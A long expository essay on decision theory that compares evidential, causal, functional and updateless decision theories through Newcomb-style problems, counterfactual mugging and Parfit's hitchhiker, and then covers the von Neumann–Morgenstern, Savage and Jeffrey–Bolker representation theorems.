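Eells also objected that the case is contrived, since the agent has to choose without knowing her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and add that the problem is unfair to EDT. If the agent lived among EDT agents, none of them would smoke, so smoking would not correlate with the lesion and her probabilities would be inaccurate. Her probabilities are accurate only if she lives among people who decide differently from her, and the problem also requires that she not know this. They recommend that philosophers drop the example.

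A better test comes from Soares and Fallenstein, and Yudkowsky and Soares retell it with termites. An agent hears a rumour that her house has an infestation that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 on receiving his letter. He sends the letter if either the house has termites or she would pay, but not both. The letter explains all this and asks for the money.

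When an EDT agent gets the letter, she reasons that if she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000, while if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000, so she pays. The tickle defence doesn't help, because she reasons this way even if she knows her own mind perfectly. CDT and FDT agents both refuse, since paying has no effect on the termites. In the FDT agent's graph, the output of her function affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house is infested.

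Suppose the chance of termites is 1% and the predictor makes no mistakes. An agent who would pay expects to lose $10,000 to termites and another $990 to the predictor, because she gets his letter in the 99% of cases where the house is sound. An agent who would refuse expects to lose only the $10,000. This case is better evidence against EDT than the smoking lesion, because the agent can know her own desires and have accurate probabilities. It counts specifically against conditioning on the letter, because an evidential agent who chose her reply before any letter arrived would refuse to pay.

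### What each model requires

Pearl arranges questions about cause and effect on a ladder with three rungs. The bottom rung, *association*, covers what to expect on observing something. The middle rung, *intervention*, covers what would happen if somebody set a variable from outside. The top rung, *counterfactuals*, covers what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen. A model that answers the questions on one rung may not contain enough information to answer those on the rung above.

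*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses the ladder to work out what each theory requires and how an agent could get it.

| Theory | Rung | How to learn the model |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | association | watch similar agents face the same decision |
| CDT | intervention, on physical variables | assign acts to similar agents at random |
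| FDT | intervention, on logical variables | nobody can yet say |

An agent can learn a model for EDT by recording what other players observed, what they did and how much they won. In Newcomb's problem, she would find that one-boxers win $990,000 on average and two-boxers $11,000.

CDT needs data from something like a randomised trial, in which the assignments come from outside the system so that the predictor can't foresee them. If an experimenter tossed a coin for each player after the predictor had filled the boxes, the players assigned to take both boxes would win $1,000 more on average than the others. Both sets of data would be correct, so collecting more of either wouldn't settle whether to take one box or two.

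An FDT agent needs to know how the world would change if a mathematical function had a different output. MacDermott and colleagues think we can often imagine this, for instance by supposing that every copy of a program behaved differently, but they object that nobody has formalised the idea well enough to say how an agent could learn what would change from observation and experiment, even in principle. Installing new code on every machine that runs the program would test a different function rather than a different output of the same one. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that, although Pearl has shown how to infer causal structure from data, nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. They say this may be the largest open problem for their theory.

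In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent's choice depends on which causal graph the theory is given. MacDermott and colleagues draw two graphs that do not differ in anything either twin could observe. In the physical graph, the twins' shared source code is a common cause of their dispositions. Intervening on one twin's disposition does not change the other's, so the agent defects. In the logical graph, an arrow runs from the agent's disposition to her twin's, so intervening on hers changes both, and she cooperates.

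FDT's graph would also be hard to draw for an agent who knew every physical detail of her surroundings. Soares and Fallenstein discuss this problem for updateless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. The agent would have to recognise her own algorithm in other machines, even if it were disguised or written in a different programming language. She would also have to decide how to treat imperfect copies. Suppose that her opponent in the twin prisoner's dilemma does what she does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If the graph has an arrow from her algorithm to her opponent's act, cooperating is worth $800,000 and defecting is worth $201,000. If it has no such arrow, defecting is better by $1,000. Nobody has given a general rule for when an imperfect resemblance justifies an arrow.

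Causal graphs have a milder version of the problem. CDT requires a single node for the agent's act, but a detailed enough description of a computer contains only transistors. Soares and Fallenstein describe a machine that may overheat if it thinks too hard about some of its options. A graph that reduces the machine's choice to one node may leave out this effect. Still, a causal theorist can point to an experiment that would test her graph, which a functional decision theorist can't yet do.

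### Causal decision theory before graphs

Yudkowsky and Soares use graphs because they are simple and easy to picture, but philosophers worked out causal decision theory without them. Stalnaker (1972), in *Letter to David Lewis*, proposed replacing the conditional probability P(S | A) in expected utility with P(A > S), the probability that S would hold if the agent did A. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, built a theory on counterfactuals of this kind. In a common notation, their formula is

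EU(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × U(A & S)

where A □→ S reads "if I were to do A, S would be the case". The input is a single probability distribution, as in EDT, but it has to cover counterfactual sentences as well as ordinary ones. The causal information is in the probabilities of those sentences. In Newcomb's problem, "if I took one box, I would get $1,000,000" is exactly as probable as the box being full, and so is "if I took both, I would get $1,001,000". Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead, as before.

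People can understand the same counterfactual in different ways. *An argument against some causal decision theories* describes someone who would like to go for a walk, but only if it isn't raining, and who has almost decided to stay in because of heavy rain. In one sense, "if I were to go for a walk, it wouldn't be raining" is true of her, since she only walks in dry weather. If she used that reading in the formula, she would go out and get soaked. On the same reading, "if I took one box, the predictor would have filled it" is also probably true. Dorst argues in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that followers of Gibbard and Harper must either accept a theory much closer to EDT than it first appears or stop defining causal decision theory by counterfactuals. To avoid both, they would have to rule out such readings by saying what the agent should hold fixed when she imagines another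 act. A causal graph states this explicitly.

Gibbard and Harper's sum also requires one definite outcome that would follow from each act. Lewis denied that there always is one. If someone could bet $10 on heads with a coin that nobody ends up tossing, perhaps it is true neither that the coin would have landed heads nor that it would have landed tails. If both counterfactuals have probability zero, the formula makes the bet worthless.

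Lewis's version, published in 1981, replaces individual counterfactuals with *dependency hypotheses*. A dependency hypothesis is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend, and don't depend, on what she does now. The agent doesn't know which hypothesis K is true, so she averages over them:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A & K)

V(A & K) is the value of doing A if K is true. Newcomb's problem has two hypotheses: the box is full whatever the agent does, or it is empty whatever the agent does. For the coin, there can be a single hypothesis under which a bet on heads would have an even chance of winning, which makes the bet worth $5.

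A dependency hypothesis works like the map from acts to outcomes in the previous section, with chances allowed in its output. The main input to Lewis's theory is therefore a probability distribution over such maps:

Δ(Act → ΔOutcome)

The agent evaluates each map K as if it were true and weights the results by her confidence in it, P(K). This confidence must not depend on which act A she is considering. An EDT agent would use P(K | A) instead, which in Newcomb's problem would again give $990,000 and $11,000.

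Armendt counts four versions of causal decision theory from this period, by Gibbard and Harper, Skyrms, Lewis, and Howard Sobel. Lewis thought they "differ mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation". Rabinowicz, in *Letters from Long Ago*, recalls finding this too ecumenical and writing a paper to show how Lewis's theory differed from Sobel's. Armendt also thinks the differences matter philosophically, though he considers the theories very similar in spirit.

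Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, take an approach much like Lewis's but use Pearl's graphs. Their agent doesn't know the true causal model. She has a probability for each of several candidates, works out the effect of an act in each with the do operator, and averages:

EU(a) = Σ U(c) × [Σ P(c | do(a), in model g) × P(g)]

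The outer sum runs over consequences c and the inner one over causal models g.

Suppose the agent in the smoking lesion problem isn't sure that smoking is harmless. In one model, the lesion causes both the smoking and the cancer. In the other, smoking raises the chance of cancer from 1% to 99%. Both models predict the same statistics about who smokes and who gets ill, so she can't tell from P alone which is right. If she gives the harmful model probability w, smoking gains her $1,000 and costs her an expected w × 0.98 × $1,000,000. The cost exceeds the gain once w is above roughly one in a thousand, so a causal agent with even slight doubts about her graph would refrain, as an evidential agent does, but for a different reason.

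### Is there a common type?

If decision theories are functions, it is natural to ask what their inputs and outputs have in common. Erik Jenner raised this in an online forum under the title *What is a decision theory as a mathematical object?*. He was looking for a space that would contain every decision theory. The only approach he knew was to treat a theory as its supposition rule, which takes a state and an act and returns a probability distribution over the worlds that would result:

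State × Act → ΔWorld

Jenner worried that "state" means something different in each theory. EDT takes a probability distribution, CDT takes a causal model and FDT takes a logical one. These rules have a common domain only if some kind of structure contains enough information for all of them. For these three, we could combine a distribution, a causal graph and a dependence graph into one large model and apply each theory to the parts it needs. But Jenner wanted a space that would also include theories nobody has thought of yet, and those might need other information.

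One reply said that finding a mathematical definition of decision theory that covers everything people care about is a big open problem. Another suggested that the most basic description is a function from sequences of bits to sequences of bits, where some of the output bits control actions. On this view, causal models are a convenient summary of what an agent learns by predicting its inputs, rather than inputs themselves. This gives every theory the same type, but it hides how the theories differ. A program that one-boxes by EDT's formula and one that one-boxes by FDT's would be the same function if they always produced the same bits from the same input.

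The remaining answer was that there may be no reason to expect a common type. We ordinarily think of choosing as comparing several things we really could do. In a deterministic world, an agent can only do what she does, so "the best possible choice" loses its ordinary meaning and needs a replacement. Theorists choose different replacements, and it would not be surprising if these were different kinds of mathematical object.

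## Does the procedure return an act or a policy?

The formulas for evidential, causal and functional decision theory all have an act, a, under argmax. An agent could compare policies, of type Observation → Act, instead. The two methods are:

- act selection: argmax over a of EU(a; x)
- policy selection: argmax over π of EU(π)

Here x is the agent's observation, π is a policy, and π(x) is the act π gives for x. Policy selection returns a whole policy, which the agent then applies to x.

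In ordinary problems, both methods lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the walker in the umbrella problem is about to hear a forecast, and the forecaster is right 90% of the time, whether or not it is going to rain. Her four policies have these expected utilities:

| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 5 |
| Never take it | 4 |
| Take it only if the forecast is for rain | 6.5 |
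| Take it only if the forecast is for dry weather | 2.5 |

The third policy is best. If she instead waits for the forecast and then compares acts, she still does what that policy prescribes. After a forecast of rain, taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it about 0.7, so she takes it. After a forecast of dry weather, taking it is worth 5 and leaving it about 8.6, so she leaves it.

The methods agree because the expected utility of a policy splits into one term for each observation:

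EU(π) = Σ P(x) × EU(π(x); x)

Each term contains only the act for that observation, so she maximises the sum by choosing the best act in every term. This assumes that the policy doesn't affect how likely each observation is, and that the value of an act after one observation doesn't depend on what she would have done after another. A predictor can break either assumption.

### FDT(P, x) or FDT(P)(x)?

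The formula that Yudkowsky and Soares give for FDT selects an act, though they mention in a footnote that they prefer a version that selects a policy. If we leave out the graph, the two versions have these types:

- FDT(P, x): World-model × Observation → Act
- FDT(P)(x): World-model → (Observation → Act)

In the second version, FDT(P) is a policy, and applying it to x gives an act. We can convert either type of function into the other by supplying the inputs together or one at a time, so we can't tell from the signature whether the agent compared acts or policies. We have to check which variable is written under argmax.

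One writer comparing these theories combined the two notations as (FDT(P, x))(x). The types fit if FDT(P, x) is a policy, but the expression then takes x as input twice. When readers asked about the notation years later, the writer decided that the procedure probably didn't need the first x.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes an algorithm that fits the simpler notation. It calculates the best policy without using any input. When an input arrives, it looks up the act that the policy gives for that input and never has to calculate another expected utility.

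Giving the procedure x as an extra input can change what an agent does. If she already has x when she chooses a policy, she can condition on it. She might then choose one policy on seeing x and a different one on seeing y, and use only the entry for x from the first and the entry for y from the second.

### Updateless decision theory

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed the theory now called updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He describes the decision-maker as a computer program with access to its own source code, S. The program receives an input X, a string of bits that records all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output string, Y.

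Dai treats the physical universe as a larger program that runs S somewhere inside it. Since the agent may not know which program the universe is, its designer gives it a list of programs to care about and a utility function over the ways they might all run. For each possible output Y, a subroutine that Dai calls "mathematical intuition" estimates how the programs would run if S returned Y on input X. The estimate has to cover programs that call S directly and also programs that contain a different subroutine with the same outputs as S. The agent returns

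Y* = argmax over Y of Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

E is a list of complete histories, one for each program, and P_Y(E) is the probability of E supposing that S returns Y on X. Dai leaves open how the mathematical intuition would work and how a designer could translate human preferences into preferences about programs.

The formula never conditions on X. The input only determines which calls to S the agent is answering. The agent can still behave as though it learns from experience. Dai shows this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and its score rises with the probability it gave to the correct colour. The policy with the highest average score over all possible draw orders is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. That is 1/2 for the first ball and, if the first was red, 4/9 for the second. An agent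 that conditioned on each draw would state the same numbers.

### Two copies with different numbers

Dai's first version of UDT selects an output for the input it has received, so it is a form of act selection. He had assumed that this would produce the best overall policy, but in February 2010 he found an apparent counterexample. In it, someone copies the agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

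Copy 1 has to work out what her choosing A would imply about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry her choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, both options are worth $10. Either way, she has no reason to prefer one option to the other, so she might choose A because it comes first in the alphabet. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

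Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, ignores the number at first and compares policies:

| On seeing 1 | On seeing 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two policies tie for best, but the copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way, for example by taking the one listed first in the table. Each copy then looks up her own number, so copy 1 answers A and copy 2 answers B.

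Act selection can succeed here. If copy 1 were certain that copy 2 would choose B, and copy 2 were certain that copy 1 would choose A, they would answer differently. But the procedure doesn't guarantee that they will have these beliefs.

*UDT1.01*, the first in a series of posts about making the theory computable, compares the problem to a game whose players are the same agent in different situations. The players all want the same result, but they can settle on a Nash equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another one. Suppose we double the reward to $20 when copy 1 chooses B and copy 2 chooses A. If both copies expect the $10 arrangement, neither can gain by changing only her own answer, so they stay with it. An agent who compares whole policies would find the $20 arrangement.

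Dai restricted his solution to agents with the same source code and preferences. He suspected that agents who differ might not reach a good and fair outcome by reasoning about how their choices are logically related, since such reasoning wasn't enough even for two copies of one agent.

Policy selection also takes much more computation. An agent's policy needs an entry for every series of observations she might make. With two possible observations at a time, two acts and ten choices to make, there are 1,023 such series and 2^1023 policies. *UDT1.01* points out that no shortcut works for every problem, because for any policy, some possible environment rewards only that policy.

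### Transparent Newcomb

An agent can select a policy without being updateless. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The first box holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if she predicts that the player would take only that box if they saw it full. Otherwise, she leaves it empty.

The player will see a full second box or an empty one, so she has four policies. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected winnings are:

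| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| take only the second box | take both | $990,010 |
| take only the second box | take only the second box | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
| take both | take only the second box | $10,010 |

Before she sees the boxes, the best policy is to leave the $1,000 if the second box is full and take it otherwise. But suppose she sees a full box and conditions on it before comparing the policies. The policies that leave the $1,000 when the box is full are now worth $1,000,000, and those that take it are worth $1,001,000, so she selects a policy of taking both boxes. An agent who conditions on the full box and compares acts instead of policies also takes both, whether she follows CDT or EDT. Her act is no longer evidence about the box's contents, because she can see them.

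The two problems therefore test different features of a procedure. The table below is for an agent who expects her copies, and any accurate prediction of her, to match her outputs.

| | Numbered copies | Transparent Newcomb, full box |
|---|---|---|
| Selects an act and conditions | may give the same answer | takes both |
| Selects an act without conditioning | may give the same answer | takes one |
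| Selects a policy and conditions | give different answers | takes both |
| Selects a policy without conditioning | give different answers | takes one |

An agent can select an act without conditioning by asking what would happen if her decision function returned that act on input x. The first version of UDT and the published formula for FDT both work this way.

MacDermott and colleagues argue that an agent must both select a policy and stop conditioning on her observation if she is to act as she would have wanted to commit herself to act. Their graphs have a node for the physical act and another for the whole decision rule (their term for a policy when there is one decision to make), but none for the rule's output on a single observation. They would be right if those two nodes were the only things she could choose, because an agent who ignored her observation and chose a physical act would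 have to do the same thing whatever she saw.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

A problem by the philosopher Derek Parfit has the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival, and the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

CDT and EDT agents would refuse to pay once they are in the city, because paying then gains them nothing. They know this, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves them behind. Judged in advance, the expected cost is $10,990 for a policy of paying and $990,000 for a policy of refusing.

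Yudkowsky and Soares consider paying the driver exactly equivalent to leaving the $1,000 in transparent Newcomb. In both cases, the agent gives up $1,000 after receiving a benefit that depended on a prediction that she would. Yet many people think it is rational to pay the driver and to take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because dying in the desert is so vivid, or because refusing to pay would betray someone who saved the agent's life. If people are responding to the betrayal, their intuition that she should pay is weaker evidence about decision theory than it first appears.

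### Counterfactual mugging

In transparent Newcomb and Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent's policy affects how likely she is to be in the situation she observes. In counterfactual mugging, it affects what she gets in a situation she knows didn't happen. *Timeline of decision theory* dates counterfactual mugging to a post by Vladimir Nesov in March 2009, five months before Dai proposed UDT.

An honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. He explains all this to her and asks for the $100.

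Dai writes the problem as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. The program calls S on "heads" to find out whether she pays, and the predictor works out the answer to the same call if the coin lands tails. With a perfect predictor, the final balances are:

| Policy on heads | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

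A policy of paying is worth $4,950 more in advance than a policy of refusing, so an updateless agent pays. Paying still has the higher average payoff with an imperfect predictor, as long as he is right more than 50.5% of the time.

An agent who conditions on heads sets the probability of the tails column to zero. She then compares paying $0 with paying $100 and refuses, whether she selects an act or a policy. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the theory, describes CDT and EDT as *dynamically inconsistent* in this case. An agent who follows either theory would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss, but refuses when it is time to pay.

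### Six theories

MacDermott and colleagues treat the supposition rule and updatelessness as separate choices. A theory can be evidential, causal or functional, and either *updateful* (it selects an act and conditions on the observation) or *updateless* (it selects a decision rule without conditioning), which gives six theories. In the formulas, RULE is the variable for the agent's decision rule.

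| Theory | Maximises | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E(V \| ACT = a, OBS = x) | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | E(V \| do(ACT = a), OBS = x), causal graph | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | E(V \| do(ACT = a), OBS = x), logical graph | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E(V \| RULE = π) | one box | one box | cooperate |
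| Updateless CDT | E(V \| do(RULE = π)), causal graph | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | E(V \| do(RULE = π)), logical graph | one box | one box | cooperate |

The transparent Newcomb column depends only on whether the theory is updateless, while the twin prisoner's dilemma column depends only on the supposition rule, because the twins observe nothing that would make an updateful theory choose differently from an updateless one. Updateless CDT defects in the dilemma because it uses the physical graph.

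As far as MacDermott and colleagues know, updateful FDT hadn't appeared in the literature before. To get a graph for it, they reverse the arrow between rule and act, so that choosing an act has a logical effect on the rule. Updateful FDT matches EDT in all three columns, but they expect the two to differ in the termite letter problem, where EDT agents pay.

Ordinary Newcomb's problem shows that "updateless" isn't a perfect label for the lower half of the table. The player observes nothing, so she has nothing to refrain from conditioning on, but CDT and updateless CDT still disagree because updateless CDT applies the do operator to her rule, and her rule affects the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues say it is difficult to construct a reasonable problem where selecting a rule and selecting an act give different results if the agent conditions on her observations in both cases, but Newcomb's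 problem is an example for causal theories.

A world-model is easier to obtain for the updateless versions of EDT and CDT than for FDT. An agent could learn one by the same methods as for ordinary EDT and CDT, except that it would observe or assign whole rules instead of acts. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only on cases such as the smoking lesion, which many philosophers consider badly defined.

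### What a prediction depends on

In some other versions of transparent Newcomb, the predictor fills the second box if she predicts that the player will take only that box, but the rule doesn't specify what the player sees when choosing. A player could then adopt the policy of taking only the second box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. If the predictor expects the player to take one box, she fills the second box, and the player takes both. If she expects the player to take both, she leaves it empty, and the player takes only that box. Either prediction is wrong, which contradicts the assumption that the predictor is accurate.

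As in matching pennies, the decision depends on the prediction, through what the player sees, and the prediction depends on the decision. The statistical claim that predictions match acts 99% of the time is also false of this player, so the problem isn't specific to causation, as MacDermott and colleagues note.

One philosopher, Christopher Meacham, avoids the contradiction by forbidding such policies. MacDermott and colleagues instead require accurate predictions to depend on the decision rule:

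Policy → Prediction

The arrows then run from the rule to the prediction, from the prediction to what the player sees, and from what she sees to her act, with none leading back. In the version above with four policies, the predictor works out what the player's rule gives for a full box. This works even for the contrary player. The predictor correctly predicts that she would take both boxes if she saw the second box full, and leaves it empty. She then takes only the empty box and gets nothing.

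*UDT1.01* extends this idea to a series of observations. An environment there is a function that takes the agent's whole policy and the history so far, and returns probabilities for the next observation:

Policy × History → ΔObservation

Other agents in such an environment can respond to anything she would do in any situation, including situations that never arise.

### Paying after losing

The updateless agent in counterfactual mugging hands over $100 even though she knows the coin has landed heads and she will never get anything in return. The player in transparent Newcomb leaves behind $1,000 that she could take. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of FDT, argues that it is rational to take both boxes in transparent Newcomb, because this guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. People who take one box usually end up richer, but on this view that doesn't make their choice rational.

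Soares and Fallenstein defend policy selection by arguing that it does better than conditioning whenever the two differ. An agent who selects policies can always choose to act as if she conditioned on her observations, while an agent who conditions can't always follow the best policy. The advantage is in the average outcome, calculated before the observation. A critic can accept that advantage and still deny that the average should guide someone who knows which case she is in. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* defends a principle of this kind for choices made in stages, that an agent should do as well as she can in her present situation even if another series of acts would have left her better off overall.

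Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to take one box if they knew in advance that they would face transparent Newcomb. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had, which avoids the trouble of arranging the commitment. They add that a rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off, whereas an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the boxes.

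The argument from commitment assumes that whatever justifies binding oneself in advance also justifies the later act. Causal decision theorists can deny this, since only the early commitment affects the prediction. Some, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that a rational agent's plans may be inconsistent over time.

Soares and Fallenstein also say that an updateless agent acts as if she can't tell whether she is making the observation or is part of someone's prediction of her behavior. If the predictor in counterfactual mugging ran a detailed simulation of her, she might be inside it when he asks for the money, and paying could then earn the $10,000. But this uncertainty changes the problem, because she no longer knows that the coin landed heads. The reasoning also gives her no reason to pay if the predictor doesn't use such a simulation.

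A different reply depends on what the agent values. In Dai's design, the utility function covers every program on the list, including those that the agent's input seems to rule out. An agent with such preferences has a reason to pay the $100, because she cares as much about the tails case, where her policy earns $10,000, as about the heads case. An agent who cares only about the world she finds herself in has no such reason. Part of the disagreement over updatelessness may therefore be about the utility function rather than the supposition rule.

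*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* keeps the updateless recommendations but justifies them differently. It presents paying as cooperation with one's past self, which it treats as separate from decision theory. People who find it absurd to leave $1,000 in a transparent box may find it easier to accept that they should keep to a plan they would have made. However, this approach gives up the claim that paying is the best choice by the agent's present standards, and someone who feels no obligation to her past self can ignore this reason for paying.

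### Which earlier standpoint?

An updateless agent judges policies from a standpoint before her observation, but there are many such standpoints. In counterfactual mugging, the obvious one is just before the coin toss, when she already knows what the predictor will do.

Suppose she judges the policies from an even earlier time, when she thought she was equally likely to meet this predictor or a second one, who gives $5,000 to anyone he predicts would refuse to pay the first. Paying is then worth half of $4,950, or $2,475, and refusing is worth half of $5,000, or $2,500, so she should refuse. When the first predictor asks for the money, she knows that the second one isn't there, but if she judges from the earlier standpoint, she can't use this knowledge to change the policies' values.

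For causal theories, the standpoint also determines which predictions the agent can affect. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher with a computer virus that, once released, will cost a wealthy artificial agent $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. He releases it against a CDT agent, which pays once the virus is out, but not against an updateless CDT agent, which has a policy of refusing.

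In a second version, the researcher predicts the agent's behaviour from a copy of its original source code. The agent can modify itself after he gets the code but before he decides whether to release the virus. Updateless CDT now recommends paying, because nothing the agent does can cause the copy to behave differently. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that policy selection is not enough and that the agent must also take into account its logical connection to the copy.

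The agent knows least at the earliest possible standpoint, though choosing that standpoint would avoid picking a date arbitrarily. *UDT1.01* objects that a policy fixed then could lock in bad decisions for a long time, and that the formula hides this difficulty by assuming a huge amount of information about the environment from the start. Its author hopes to find an algorithm that learns which commitments are beneficial and when to leave a decision to its later self, and expects this to require limits on the environments the algorithm must handle.

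## Are probabilities and utilities inputs, or are they read off from preferences?

The formulas for evidential, causal and functional decision theory all start from a probability distribution and a utility function. An engineer could write both into a machine. A person has no such list of numbers to consult, and many decision theorists think that her probabilities and utilities only summarise her preferences. The two readings have opposite types:

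- as inputs: Probability × Utility → Preference
- as a summary: Preference → Probability × Utility

A *representation theorem* shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions, called axioms, ranks her options as if she were maximising expected utility for some probabilities and utilities.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem derives utilities from preferences but takes probabilities as an input. As Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues present it, the agent ranks lotteries whose probabilities she knows. Her ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous. It must also satisfy *independence*, which means that if she prefers one lottery to another, mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportion doesn't reverse her preference. If her ranking meets these conditions, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected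 utility.

On the summary reading, an agent can't use "maximise expected utility" to work out what to prefer, because she has no utilities until she has preferences. She can only use it to check whether her preferences fit together. According to *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgment that explains a person's choices, so these preferences need not be patterns of behaviour.

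*Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* points out that a theorem can also produce a unique probability function that doesn't measure how confident a person is. In an example, the philosopher Lyle Zynda replaces each probability p with a "degree of belief" b = 9p + 1, so the walker in the umbrella problem has 6.4 for rain and 4.6 for no rain. She then adds up b × u − u instead of b × u. Taking the umbrella scores 45 and leaving it 36, which are nine times the original 5 and 4. Her preferences are the same for every choice, so they can't show whether her degrees of belief are p or b.

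### Savage's framework

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived probability and utility together. He started with a set of states S, a set of outcomes C, and acts, which are functions of type S → C. If an agent's ranking of the acts satisfies his axioms, there is a probability P on states and a bounded utility u on outcomes such that she weakly prefers act f to act g exactly when

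Σ P(s) × u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s) × u(g(s))

Both sums run over the states s. P is unique, and u is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

A choice between $100 if it rains and $100 if it doesn't shows how the walker's preferences can reveal a probability. If she prefers the first, she thinks rain is more likely. One of Savage's axioms requires her to give the same answer whatever the prize, as long as she wants it. Comparing rain with other events, such as runs of coin tosses, then narrows the probability down to a number.

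Savage needs the agent to rank every function from states to outcomes (his *rectangular field assumption*), which includes far more acts than anyone could perform. The umbrella problem has two states and three outcomes, so there are nine such functions, but the walker can perform only two. She must also rank an "act" that leaves her dry and unencumbered if it rains and wet if it doesn't. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an agent who must rank controlling whether there is a nuclear attack by flipping a coin.

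Some of these functions are constant, such as getting wet whatever the weather. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, objects to relying on constant acts because a reasonable agent might regard them as impossible. The objection is weaker now because later theorists need fewer constant acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* credits Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu with recovering essentially Savage's result from just two.

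Savage also needs outcomes whose value doesn't depend on anything uncertain. One of his examples was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, replies that a swimmer might get cramp and even drown, so how much someone wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks these are. Only complete possible worlds clearly qualify as outcomes.

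### Newcomb's problem in Savage's framework

Each state in Savage's formula has one probability, which the agent uses for every act. In Newcomb's problem, if the states are "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty", taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. The player cannot enter the fact that 99% of one-boxers find a full box, because that would require the probability of a full box given an act, and Savage's P covers only states.

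If the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", the same formula favours taking one box. Savage's axioms don't determine which states to use, so they don't settle the problem.

Allan Gibbard added two conditions to exclude unsuitable states. As Joyce reports them, the agent must be certain what each act would lead to in each state, in every respect she cares about, and certain that no act would change which state holds. The second condition excludes "the predictor is right" as a state. If the box is full and the player takes only that box, the predictor is right, but would have been wrong had the player taken both. "The box is full" meets this condition because it would have been true either way.

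With these conditions, Savage's theorem becomes a foundation for causal decision theory. Broome goes further and calls Savage's theory the leading example of a causal theory. A one-boxer can reply that Savage's framework doesn't apply when acts are evidence about states, which is a reason to look for a framework that can represent such evidence.

### The Jeffrey–Bolker framework

Richard Jeffrey proposed such a framework in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and Ethan Bolker supplied its representation theorem. Acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, so "I take the umbrella", "it rains" and "I get wet" are the same type of thing. Jeffrey defined an act as a proposition that is "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases" (quoted in Garrabrant et al.).

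| | Probability | Utility | What the agent ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage | State → Number | Outcome → Number | functions from states to outcomes |
| Jeffrey–Bolker | Proposition → Number | Proposition → Number | propositions |

Jeffrey's word for the utility of a proposition is *desirability*, written V. If X and Y can't both be true,

V(X or Y) = [P(X)V(X) + P(Y)V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

The desirability of a proposition is therefore the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. EDT recommends an act with the highest desirability in this sense.

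Savage combines two prospects by attaching them to states, such as fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. Jeffrey joins them with "or" and keeps the probabilities they already have, so the agent never has to imagine an impossible gamble. He considered this his theory's main advantage.

Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, presented the theorem to philosophers. The preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and must satisfy two further axioms:

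- *Averaging*: if the agent prefers X to Y, and they can't both be true, then "X or Y" ranks strictly between them.
- *Impartiality*: suppose X and Y are equally desirable and Z is more or less desirable than both. If she is indifferent between "X or Z" and "Y or Z", she must remain indifferent when any other proposition incompatible with X and Y replaces Z.

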